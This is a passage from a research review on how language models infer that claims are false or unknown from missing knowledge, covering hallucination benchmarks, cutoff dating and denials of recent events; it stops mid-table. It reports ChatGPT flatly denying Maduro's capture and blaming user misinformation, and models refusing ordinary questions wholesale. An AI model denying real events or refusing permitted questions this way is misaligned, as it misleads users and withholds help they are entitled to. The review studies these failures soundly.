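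Gemini 3 Flash's results show why d′ is needed. The model's self-reports matched its actual performance on 90.7% of questions, but it answered 92.7% correctly, so it would have scored higher by always claiming to know. Its published figures imply that it claimed to know the answer to 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong, which gives a d′ of only 0.68. GPT 5.2 scored 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95. A model that claims to know the answers to most of the questions it gets wrong will rarely detect that a fact is missing.

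Park and colleagues then trained five small open models to report more accurately what they know. Their method makes many copies of a model with small random changes, scores each copy, and moves the model towards the changes that scored well. A copy earns one point for a right answer and one for a matching self-report. If only the self-report counted, a model could get full marks by answering every question wrong and reporting that it didn't know the answers.

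This raised d′ from 0.29 to 1.02 in Qwen2.5-3B, and to between 0.89 and 0.94 in the other four models. The improvement carried over to a prompt not used in training, which instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. The 3B model's choice between answering and abstaining matched its knowledge 78% of the time, up from 60%.

Park and colleagues also taught Qwen2.5-1.5B half of a set of questions and answers about invented events, and it then answered about half of the set correctly. Its d′ on these questions was 0.20, which rose to 0.65 after training on self-reports about ordinary trivia. They conclude that the model was using its stored knowledge and not just reacting to familiar questions. This is good evidence that the skill extends to new facts, but it doesn't fully rule out familiarity, because the teaching also made those questions familiar. The self-reports are also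 still about whether the model can answer a question, so the higher d′ doesn't show that models can estimate r for an event that may not have happened.

### Reasoning as an aid to recall

Many current models can generate reasoning before they answer. This can help even with questions that leave nothing to work out, such as where Oasis played its first gig. The reasoning models tested by Calderon and colleagues used it to recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall immediately. They recovered at most about 20% of the facts they had *not* stored, so reasoning probably helps mainly by improving retrieval.

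Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons why reasoning improves recall. One is the extra computation, which helps even when the text has no content. When they replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. On the first set, results got worse once the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

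The content of the reasoning helps too. The model gave the wrong name when it was asked for the tenth king of Nepal and answered immediately. The researchers then gave it a list of the other kings from its own earlier reasoning, without the statement that revealed the answer, and it correctly named Birendra. Meaningless text of the same length didn't help.

Reasoning models don't always search their own knowledge as well as they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found that adding "think step-by-step" to factual questions raised GPT-OSS-20B's recall by 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points on two sets of questions. The gains are small, but they show that recall depends on the prompt as well as on what a model has learned.

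### Is a failure after long reasoning stronger evidence?

If reasoning raises r, failing to recall a claim after reasoning should be stronger evidence against it than failing to recall it without reasoning. The table gives a rough calculation from Calderon and colleagues' figures for Gemini-3-Pro, where r is the share of facts the model had stored multiplied by the share of stored facts it could recall. The calculation starts the claim at even odds and includes no false records.

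| Source of the fact | r, immediate answer | Probability left | r, after reasoning | Probability left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-visited Wikipedia pages | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| Most-visited Wikipedia pages | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

So failing to recall a claim after reasoning is stronger evidence that the claim is false, especially for well-known facts. For obscure facts, there is still about a one in six chance that the claim is true.

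Reasoning also creates a risk that the model will invent facts along the way. In the first set of questions Gekhman and colleagues used, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because harder questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

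An invented fact can act as a false record. Suppose that reasoning raises r from 0.70 to 0.90 but also raises the chance of a false record, f, from 0.05 to 0.30. Finding nothing would then be stronger evidence against a claim, lowering its probability from 0.5 to 0.13 instead of 0.24. But finding a record would be weaker evidence for it, raising the probability to 0.75 instead of 0.93. These values of f are only illustrative. Gekhman and colleagues asked questions that had true answers, so they didn't measure how often a model produces a record of something that never happened.

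The calculation also assumes that the model notices its failure. In these experiments, a failure was usually a wrong answer, which the researchers identified by comparing it with the right one. A model that has produced a wrong name has no obvious sign of missing knowledge to reason from.

A model's confidence estimates can be more accurate when they are made after it answers. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to estimate its confidence and compared estimates made before and after it answered. AUROC rose from 0.785 before answering to 0.884 after in one subject area, and from 0.650 to 0.725 in another. The earlier estimate took a few hundredths of a second, while the later one could be made only once the whole answer was written.

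Fu and colleagues measured how J changed as a model reasoned through 440 mathematics problems. As the model saw more of its own reasoning, J moved towards 1 in cases where it finally replied "yes" and towards 0 where it replied "no". This alone shows only growing certainty, but J also became better at predicting whether the solution was right. Its AUROC rose from 0.60 with the question alone to 0.74 with three quarters of the reasoning and 0.91 with all of it. Much of the gain came in the last quarter, when the solution may already contain the answer, so by then the model was partly checking a result. The gain may be smaller when a model is trying to recall a fact.

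Reasoning might also help a model estimate r, though these experiments didn't test this. For example, a model could list the scorers in every World Cup final instead of trying to recall whether a particular footballer scored in one. If the list is complete and the footballer isn't on it, the model has good grounds for saying "no", much as people can say that Moldavia is not a US state.

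## Whether models call unfamiliar things false, unknown or real

Researchers can test how models handle missing knowledge by asking about things that don't exist. No model can have learned a fact about an invented disease, so any description of it is a hallucination. A model can deny that the disease exists, admit that it doesn't know, or describe it as if it were real. Only the denial could result from a lack-of-knowledge inference, though it could also have a simpler cause.

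### Inventing 62,411 things

*PHANTOMBENCH* (2026) tested 23 models on invented terms and names. Jung and Gonen started from 17 collections of real medical, scientific and legal terms and real names of events, places and creative works. To invent a term, their program joined parts of two real words and put the result into an existing term. For example, "enteric" and "macromolecule" gave "entermolecule", which turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". Other invented terms contain only real words, such as "urodynamic carotid stenosis". For names, the program combined a common pattern with a rarer phrase, as in "Battle for Wagner".

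This gave 109,573 candidates, some of which were bound to be real by chance. Jung and Gonen therefore searched for each one in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents and more than 2.6 trillion tokens. They discarded the 31,001 candidates that appeared even once, then removed some names to avoid overusing any pattern. That left 36,901 terms and 25,510 names.

This filter is itself a lack-of-knowledge inference. Jung and Gonen argue that real terms and names "tend to be documented somewhere", so one that never appears in such a large collection probably doesn't exist. To check this, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash search the web for a sample of 2,260 items, and it flagged 104 (4.6%) as existing. They also searched Dolma for different wordings of the same items and found 156 (6.9%), though some of these wordings meant something else. Leaving out either group changed no hallucination rate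 by more than 1.7 percentage points.

These figures give a rough estimate of the collection's expected recall, r. If all the discarded candidates were real, and 4.6% of the others were too, Dolma contained about 90% of the real candidates. A term's absence from Dolma is therefore good evidence that it isn't real, but not proof. Dolma also ends in 2023, so it is little help in judging newer terms.

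### The same term in different questions

Jung and Gonen asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, when it originated or took place, and where. Another model judged whether each answer abstained. An answer counted as abstaining if it denied that the thing existed, admitted ignorance, suggested a typing error or asked for context. Any other answer counted as a hallucination.

Six widely used open models, with 7 to 12 billion weights, answered questions about every item in the benchmark. On average, they treated the item as real in 16.2% of answers when asked directly whether it existed and 33.4% when asked what it meant. Across all four questions, the models' rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

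The table gives hallucination rates for some of these models and several others on a sample of 1,060 invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where did it originate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
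| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 7.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash treated 6.3% of the terms as real when asked directly, but explained the meaning of 41.6%. So for at least 35% of the terms, it abstained when asked directly but invented a definition in reply to the second question.

Asking "What does this term mean?" presupposes that the term exists, unlike asking "Does this term exist?" The presupposition is some evidence that the term is real, because people seldom ask about the meaning of terms that nobody uses. It raises the prior, p, so a model that has no record of the term has some reason to be slower to deny its existence. This is a reason to answer "I don't know this term", but not to make up a definition.

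A question that asks for a definition may also keep a model from making this inference. The model may start writing the definition without checking whether the term exists, even if it would have answered correctly when asked that directly. Ghetti and Alexander found a similar gap in five-year-olds, who could rate some events as more memorable than others but didn't always use that judgment to reject events that hadn't happened.

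Presupposition can't be the whole explanation, because asking when a term originated also presupposes that it exists. Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated on only 0.9% of these questions, far less often than when asked directly whether the term existed. Jung and Gonen suggest that a date question allows fewer plausible answers than a question about meaning. A model can also guess what "urodynamic carotid stenosis" might mean from its parts, but the parts don't suggest a date. The scoring may also exaggerate the difference, since it counts "this term has no specific date of origin" as abstention even though that answer treats the term as real.

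### Larger, reasoning and specialist models

Larger models were not consistently better. In the Qwen 3 family, the share of invented terms that models defined fell from 22.8% with 1.7 billion weights to 8.0% with 14 billion, then rose to 13.7% with 32 billion. On questions about where an invented event or other named thing was, the rate fell from 33.3% to 16.1%, then rose to 43.1%. Llama 3.3 70B defined 50.9% of the invented terms, almost twice as many as Llama 3.1 8B, though the two models come from different releases and so differ in more than size.

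An earlier test separates size from release more clearly. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models about two kinds of invented things. They made the first kind by mixing words from real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, as in the animal "Penapis lusitanica". For the second kind, they had language models invent businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, then searched the web to check that the names were unused. They also measured how often models refused to answer questions about facts in Wikipedia, which the models had probably read.

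| Model | Accepted mixed names | Accepted invented businesses, events and products | Refused Wikipedia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 6.6% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.7% | 7.3% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 2.3% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9% | 14.8% | 20.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | 78.0% | 7.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5% | 13.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% | 4.1% |

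Llama 3.3 70B accepted many more invented things than Llama 3.1 70B and refused far fewer ordinary questions. The two models are the same size, so training can change a model's willingness to answer in both cases at once. The low acceptance rates of the Llama 3.1 models are less impressive given how often they refused, since a model that never answered anything would get a perfect score on invented things. Jung and Gonen also found in their own data that the models that abstained most on invented things tended to abstain more on common real ones.

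Reasoning models recognised many terms as invented when asked directly but did badly on other questions. DeepSeek-R1 32B treated 9.4% of invented terms as real when asked directly, but defined 67.0% when asked what they meant. More reasoning seemed to help GPT-OSS 20B, which defined 54.8% at the low reasoning setting and 41.0% at the medium one. However, these rates include only finished answers, and the model often ran out of space at the medium setting. It finished 80% of its answers about meaning and only 25% of those about where a term originated. If it was more likely to run out of space on terms it would have hallucinated about, part of the improvement comes from excluding those answers.

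Specialist training has had mixed results. In principle it should help, because a model that knows more about medicine has a higher r for medical terms. MedGemma 4B treated 47.2% of invented medical terms as real, compared with 90.1% for the general model it was built on. But BioMistral 7B did worse than its general counterpart (76.0% against 66.8%), and so did SaulLM 7B, a legal model, on invented legal terms (89.7% against 63.8%). Training on specialist texts may teach a model to write fluently about anything that resembles a technical term without teaching it to recognize when it doesn't know a term.

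### What a correct "it does not exist" shows

A model can correctly deny that a term exists without considering whether it would have known about a real one. The denial may only be a response to an unfamiliar or odd-looking name.

To see how models treat real things they know little about, Jung and Gonen asked the same questions about rare terms and names, which appeared at most 15 times in Dolma, and common ones, which appeared at least 500 times. They compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question and type of item. The rates for invented things correlated at 0.777 with those for rare things but only 0.306 with those for common things. Models therefore seem to treat invented and rare things alike, because both correlations would be high if some models simply abstained more than others on everything.

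The models also abstained in similar ways when asked about invented and rare things. Jung and Gonen sorted abstentions into five types: expressing uncertainty, suggesting another term, asking for context, guessing from the parts of the term, and declining to give a detail while assuming that the thing exists. They then measured how much the mix of types differed, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The median difference was 0.09 between invented and rare things and 0.43 between invented and common things.

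This is expected if models respond to unfamiliarity. It isn't necessarily a fault, because a model that has never learned a rare term can't tell it from an invented one, and the sensible answer to both is often "I don't know". But none of the five types is a flat denial, so the results don't show how often models wrongly claim that a rare but real thing doesn't exist. A model that denies whatever it doesn't recognise would make that error, and Gemma-4-12B's refusals in Brzezinka's study raised the same concern.

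Models also hallucinated more about invented things whose names looked more plausible, for instance because they closely resembled the real terms they came from, but the correlations were only about 0.2 in size.

Differences between subjects are much larger. GPT-4o accepted 91.4% of the invented bacteria in HalluLens, 82.1% of the plants and 21.8% of the medicines. Most species of bacteria get little attention, so never having come across one is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Much more is probably written about a medicine on sale, so it is easier to justify denying that an unfamiliar one exists. This is the order one would expect if GPT-4o were sensitive to r. But a low r only justifies admitting ignorance, and GPT-4o described most of the bacteria as if they were real.

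The Gemma 2 models accepted none of the invented medicines, but Bang and colleagues explain that the models refused to give information about any medicine, real or invented. The result is therefore not evidence of good judgement.

An answer that correctly rejects one thing can still invent another. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 abstentions by hand and found false or invented information in 11. For example, when asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B replied that there didn't seem to be a well-documented event of that name. It then hallucinated that a Delta plane was grounded in 2017 because of a train derailment near Atlanta's airport.

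### Real, fictional or made up

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, compared real things such as penicillin, well-known fictional ones such as the Millennium Falcon, and made-up ones such as a drug called tavoxidine. Models completed sentences like "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is", and the researchers scored the probabilities of the two possible answers:

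belief = P(real) / [P(real) + P(fictional)]

On average, Qwen3-14B's score was 87.4 percentage points higher for real things than for made-up ones, and Llama-3.3-70B's was 78.0 points higher. The gaps between real and fictional things were 84.8 and 86.5 points, respectively.

A model can judge Harry Potter and tavoxidine "not real" for different reasons. It has learned that Harry Potter is a character in novels, which is positive evidence that he isn't real. It has no such evidence about tavoxidine and can rely only on the lack of a record or the strangeness of the name. The results therefore show that models can favour "not real" for unfamiliar things without a stored fact that rules out their existence. However, the question doesn't offer "unknown" as an answer. The examples of real things are also famous, so an obscure real drug might have scored as low as tavoxidine.

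Further training can easily weaken this tendency. Nutter and colleagues trained the models on synthetic documents, a method that safety researchers use to give a model chosen beliefs or behaviours. The documents treated certain invented companies and other invented things as real. The models learned to treat these as real, but they also became more likely to do the same with other made-up things. The gap between real and made-up things fell from 87.4 to 31.4 points in Qwen and from 78.0 to 22.6 in Llama. In Qwen, belief that Harry Potter is real rose from 1% to 55%.

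One explanation is that the documents taught the models that things they have never heard of may well exist. But the training did wider damage, since it also made the models' preferences less consistent, and a lack of information about Harry Potter can't explain their belief that he is real. Nutter and colleagues found that they could avoid much of this by training the base model on the documents and adding the resulting change in weights to the chat model. The gaps then stayed at 69.7 and 66.1 points. This suggests that training the chat model directly had interfered with what it learned when its developers turned it into an assistant. Fu and colleagues likewise found that teaching a finished model new facts could spoil its judgement of what it knows.

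### True, false or neither

Calling a thing unreal is different from calling a statement about it false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) studied statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", in which both places are invented. They define a statement as false for a model only if the model's knowledge sufficiently supports its negation. If the model's knowledge supports neither the statement nor its negation, the statement is neither true nor false for that model.

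Researchers trained classifiers on the internal activity of 16 open models, with about 3 to 14 billion weights each, as the models processed statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. The classifiers could separate statements about invented things from both true and false ones. So the models don't internally represent statements about invented things as a kind of falsehood. Classifiers trained only to distinguish true from false often assigned these statements to one of those two groups with high confidence.

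The models' own answers were less discriminating. When they had to choose a label, they tended to overuse one, as Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct did with "false". A model that overuses "false" will correctly reject many false claims. It will also seem to be reasoning from a lack of knowledge when it rejects invented ones, but it may only be biased toward that label.

Whether "neither" is the best label depends on how one treats missing facts. Under the closed-world assumption, "Staakess is located in Marbate" is false and "Staakess is not located in Marbate" is true, because no record places the city there. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad label both statements "neither", which follows the open-world assumption. A model that concluded with good reason that Staakess doesn't exist would therefore be marked wrong for calling the first statement false.

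The third signal may also be mostly a reaction to unfamiliar names, like the signals that Ferrando and colleagues found, because all the "neither" statements contain invented words. To show that a model represents a missing fact, researchers would need statements that it couldn't know to be true or false about familiar people or places, such as a claim that a famous chemist won a swimming medal at school. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements may not capture how models represent ordinary unknown facts.

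Unfamiliar statements can also change a model's judgement of things it knows. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models a list of 100 statements and then asked whether a different, true statement was correct. Some lists came from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Others were about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk. They measured how often models stopped calling a true statement true after reading the list.

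For statements about cities, the median rate was 27% after familiar fiction and 51–53% after the two kinds of unfamiliar list. For word meanings, it was 34% after fiction and 49% or 67% after the unfamiliar lists. The researchers counted "false" and "neither" together as "not true", so the models may have become either more sceptical or less certain. Either way, whether a model rejects a claim can depend on the rest of the prompt as well as on what the model has learned about the claim.

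### Why some gaps get filled

Models invent some kinds of fact much more readily than others. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on how models represent relations, such as the relation between a landmark and its country. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on SyntHal, a set of questions they built about 15 relations, with 200 invented subjects for each. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata found possible real matches for only 5 of the 3,000 subjects.

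A relation is linear if one simple formula can turn the model's vector for any subject into roughly the right vector for the answer:

o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the vector for a landmark and o is the vector for its country. The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every landmark. Lu and colleagues fitted them to three quarters of a set of real examples and tested them on the rest. Their measure of linearity is how much the formula improves the match in direction between the two vectors:

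Δcos = average of [cos(Ws + b, o) − cos(s, o)]

A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. If the vector for the Eiffel Tower has a cosine of 0.05 with the vector for France, and the formula raises this to 0.95, the improvement is 0.90. Lu and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.94 for a landmark's country, 0.92 for a star's constellation and 0.62 for a company's chief executive.

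Suppose a user asks which country "Tedoso Hall", an invented landmark, is in. W and b don't depend on having learned about a particular landmark, so if the model uses something like this formula, it can still produce a vector close to those of real countries and answer "United States", as one model did. In that case recall doesn't fail, so the model has no absence of knowledge to reason from. There is no comparable shortcut for chief executives, so the model depends more on having stored the particular fact, and may be more likely to abstain when it hasn't. Even so, when asked who runs the invented company Dalete Systems, a model replied "Golan Vekstein".

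The more linear a relation was, the more often models invented answers. The correlation was 0.58 in Llama, 0.60 in Qwen, 0.66 in Gemma and 0.84 in Mistral. But when the subjects were real, models answered correctly more often for linear relations. The structure that helps a model give the right country for a real landmark may also lead it to give a country for an invented one.

Such a model has a high chance of a false record, which is f in the formula for finding no record. If it places an invented star in Scorpius, that is almost no evidence that the star exists, because the model would probably have named some constellation anyway.

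However, these results are correlations across 15 relations. Lu and colleagues didn't alter the models' activity to test whether this mechanism causes the invented answers, or check whether the formula maps the invented names to the answers the models gave. Linear relations may also have fewer possible answers, which makes guessing easier. For example, there are only a few continents but a huge number of possible chief executives. Linearity remained a significant predictor under five of six controls for this kind of difference, but not when the researchers controlled for the effective number of possible answers. Easier guessing is therefore still a serious alternative explanation.

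Instructions had a larger effect than any difference between relations. In the main experiment, Lu and colleagues told the models to answer with a single short phrase. They then tested the models without that instruction, and with an instruction to answer only if they knew and otherwise reply "I don't know".

| Instruction | Gemma 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
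| Answer with a short phrase | 63.5% | 20.5% | 48.0% | 87.1% |
| None | 37.8% | 0.1% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Answer only if you know | 0.0% | 0.03% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

These are the shares of questions for which the models invented an answer. The last row shows that models can avoid inventing answers, even for highly linear relations. But every question in this test was about an invented subject, so a model that always replied "I don't know" would also have scored zero.

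"I don't know" is also a better answer to some of these questions than denying that the subject exists. One subject is called Emily Brown, a name many real people have. A model can't identify her father, but it has no grounds for concluding that she doesn't exist.

### Varying memorability and knowledge together

Gentner and Collins varied both how memorable an event was and how much the person knew about the subject. None of these studies of language models does that. Bang and colleagues came closest to varying knowledge, by setting their invented businesses and events in cities and countries that books mention rarely, moderately often or very often.

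Models accepted the most inventions in places with a middling number of mentions. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite result, but the figure and the explanation support this one.) Bang and colleagues suggest that models recognise their ignorance of little-known places and know enough about famous ones to spot an invention, but are less sure what they know about places in between.

If models judged claims by r alone, acceptance would fall steadily as knowledge of a place increases. The result for famous places fits this, but the result for little-known ones doesn't. A model that knows hardly anything about a town has little reason to deny that a certain café exists there. It may abstain just because the town's name is unfamiliar. The averages also combine businesses with events, so they don't show whether models are more likely to reject something that would have attracted attention.

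A better test would ask about an earthquake that destroyed a city centre and about a new café, each in a well-known city and in an obscure town, and would let the model answer "true", "false" or "unknown". The value of r is high for the earthquake in the well-known city and low for the café in the obscure town. A model that has no record of either and reasons from what it should know would therefore call the earthquake claim false and the café claim unknown. A model that reacts only to unfamiliar names would be more likely to reject the café claim, because it doesn't recognise the town.

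## Denying events that happened after training

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later, the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and added that the United States had not invaded Venezuela. That version of ChatGPT had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, more than a year before the raid, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026).

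ChatGPT also suggested reasons the user might be confused, including "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation", as Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*. Perplexity, an AI search engine, also rejected the premise of the question and replied that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake. Claude first said it had no such information and then searched for it.

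Models can also deny events months after they happen. In *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, Earp (2026) describes asking ChatGPT 5.2 why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had won the prize the previous October. By Earp's account, ChatGPT stuck to a demonstrably false claim.

### Why the missing record meant nothing

No text about the raid could have been in ChatGPT's training data, so expected recall, r, was zero, and the model's lack of any record of the raid was not evidence against the claim.

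Suppose the capture seemed unlikely until the user's question, which takes it for granted, raised its probability to 0.5. Finding no record of it should leave the probability at 0.5. A model that mistakenly places the capture before its cutoff might set r at 0.99, because such news would be widely reported, and the probability would fall to 0.01. The same mistake about a small-town council vote, which few people would report, would barely lower the probability. The error is therefore larger for more important events, even though importance makes a missing memory better evidence in ordinary cases, like the handshake with Nixon.

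Users often don't give the date of an event, so a model may have to allow for both possibilities:

r = P(the event, if real, came before the cutoff) × r for such events before the cutoff

If the two possibilities are equally likely, r for the capture is about 0.5, and the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.34. That drop justifies some doubt, but it is far too small to justify saying "That didn't happen".

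### What could make a model deny a real event

WIRED's test doesn't show why ChatGPT denied the capture. One possible cause is a lack-of-knowledge inference with a mistaken value of r. The model may also have rejected the claim because it was so dramatic, regardless of what was in its memory. Such a reaction could come from training to resist misinformation. ChatGPT's remark about social media fits this explanation, but a model's account of its answer may not describe what produced it.

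The model may also have relied on an outdated fact. Its training data described Maduro as president, which seems to contradict the news of his capture. This would resemble SCHOLAR's reasoning that São Paulo is not in Chile because it is in Brazil, except that a country's president changes over time. Some models may call too many claims false in general. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found that models chose "refutes" too often on one set of real-world claims.

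Researchers could tell these causes apart by changing one feature of a claim at a time and checking whether denials become less common.

| Possible cause | Change that should reduce denials |
|---|---|
| Lack-of-knowledge inference | Use an equally likely event that few people would report |
| Low prior for dramatic claims | Use an equally newsworthy event that people expected |
| Training against misinformation | Describe the same event in dry language, or test the base model |
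| Outdated fact | Use an event that contradicts nothing the model learned, such as an earthquake |
| Mistaken idea of today's date | State the date |
| Habit of answering "false" | Reverse the claim, so that "false" becomes the right answer |

Elections would be useful for such a test. The result of a presidential election makes the front pages whether the favourite or an outsider wins, so r is about the same in both cases, but the prior is much lower for the outsider. If a model denied only the outsider's victory, the low prior would be the likely reason.

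When a model denies an event that happened after its training, it is hard to tell whether the cause is a mistaken date or an inference from its lack of knowledge, because the first can lead to the second. A model that takes the current year to be 2024 will expect to know about any event a user mentions, so it may conclude that an unfamiliar event didn't happen. If telling the model the date stopped the denials, both explanations would still be possible.

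### Why models misjudge where their knowledge ends

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) measured when models' knowledge of the news ends. They wrote 1,713 questions about events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week, choosing questions that people could not easily have answered before the event, such as the date of an actor's death. The models could reply "I don't know". Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm searched for dates at which the average score dropped.

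| Model | Cutoff stated by developer | Cutoff stated by model | Measured drops | Refusals after last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Nov 2024 | late 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | Jul 2024 | Mar 2024, Jun 2024 | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Sep 2023 | 96% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 | 32% |
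| Gemma 3 4B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Jan 2024 | 13% |

Many models' scores dropped more than once. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 for news from February 2023 onward, and then to 0.05 for news from December 2024 onward. It therefore had less knowledge of the almost two years before its final cutoff than of earlier years. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that different stages of training may have had different cutoffs. Another likely reason is that people keep writing about an event for years, so training data contains far less text about the last months before the cutoff than data collected later would.

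In either case, r starts to fall before the stated cutoff. The last drop came three months before that date for Llama 3.3 and seven months before it for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The lack of any record of an event from those months would therefore be weak grounds for a model to deny it, even given the exact official cutoff.

When a model's knowledge ends also depends on the subject. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on 2,226 dated US financial facts, such as monthly inflation figures and share prices. Llama 3.3 70B did no better than chance on facts dated after mid-2021, two years before its last drop in accuracy on general news. It still claimed to know the figures for dates up to early 2023.

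Models can't inspect their training data to find out when it ends, so when asked for their cutoff, they answer from what they have learned. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, the official cutoff of GPT-3.5, and may have been repeating a date from text about that much older OpenAI model. A model that puts its cutoff too early will say "I don't know" too often. Putting it too late is worse, because the model then expects to know about events its training data couldn't cover, and may falsely deny that they happened.

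Models may also treat their training cutoff as the present. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured which year models treat as current in two ways. They asked the models directly, and they had them continue phrases such as "In 1960 there" to find the first year for which a present or future verb was more likely than a past one. Across 13 base models, the year found by the second method was on average within ten months of the end of the training data.

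When asked directly what year it was, chat-trained models also gave a year within one year of the end of their data. The open model OLMo 2 answered 2023, the most common year in its chat-training examples. Before chat training, its answers were scattered, and the most common years in its pretraining data were 2008 and 2010. So unless somebody gives a model the date, it tends to behave as if no time has passed since its data ended, and it treats hardly any event as too recent to know about.

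### How models judge later claims

Some fact-checking tests compare claims from before and after models' cutoffs. *RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on judging claims as true, false or "unknown", using material from fact-checking websites and earlier collections. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines how many claims of each kind a model finds with how often its verdicts are right, was 70.07% on claims from before 2024 and 48.74% on claims from 2025. Its verdicts on the 2025 claims had a correlation of −0.022 with the truth, so they were no better than guesses.

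GPT-4o answered "unknown" to 29.0% of the later claims, compared with 7.5% of the earlier ones, but it still gave a definite verdict on the other 71%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell less, from 72.91% to 64.36%, and it answered "unknown" to only 9% of the later claims. These results are from 2025, and the models are now old.

Because the claims included both true and false ones, the fall in GPT-4o's score could equally mean that it denied more real events or that it believed more falsehoods. Also, r was not zero for some of the later claims. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that models can often judge a newly published claim from older facts, such as when it concerns history or an established policy.

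*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer set of denials. The researchers collected 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025 that models had judged wrongly when they had no evidence to consult. The models could answer only "support" or "refute", so each error was a rejection of something that had really happened. But the researchers discarded the claims that models got right, so the number doesn't measure how common such errors are. The models also had no way to answer "unknown".

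Qian and colleagues let models admit ignorance by listing each possible value twice among the answers, once as something the model knew and once as a guess. For facts after the measured end of their knowledge, the models usually said that they didn't know. GPT-5 did so for all 231 facts, GPT-4o 97% of the time, DeepSeek-V3.2 96% and Llama 3.3 70B 78%.

GPT-5 can recognise that a fact is too recent for it to know, at least when the question gives the date and "I do not know" is one of the options. A user who asks whether a president has been captured usually gives neither a date nor that option. A question about last month's inflation rate also gives the model no event to deny, since there must have been a rate.

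None of these tests shows how often a model that is free to choose its answer says "false", rather than "unknown", about an event that happened after its training. The Maduro case shows that chatbots sometimes deny such events in ordinary use, but not how often.

### Asking a model what its verdict rests on

Requiring a model to state its grounds might make it easier to tell a denial based on knowledge from one based on nothing. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, used this procedure to check that GPT-4o-mini, with a cutoff of October 2023, was unfamiliar with the claims in their experiment.

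Guo and colleagues first asked the model when each of 20 events or topics had happened, whether it had reliable knowledge of it, and which facts it could recall. For eight of them, including the 2024 Paris Olympics and the collapse of a Baltimore bridge, the model answered that it had no knowledge and that they came after its cutoff. They then gave the model 800 false claims that another model had invented about these eight. For each claim, it had to answer "true", "false" or "uncertain" and choose one of four reasons for its answer.

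| Stated grounds | Claims (of 800) | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| A specific fact from training | 1 | not given |
| General knowledge of the topic | 370 | 4.36 |
| Resemblance to a known conspiracy theory | 31 | not given |
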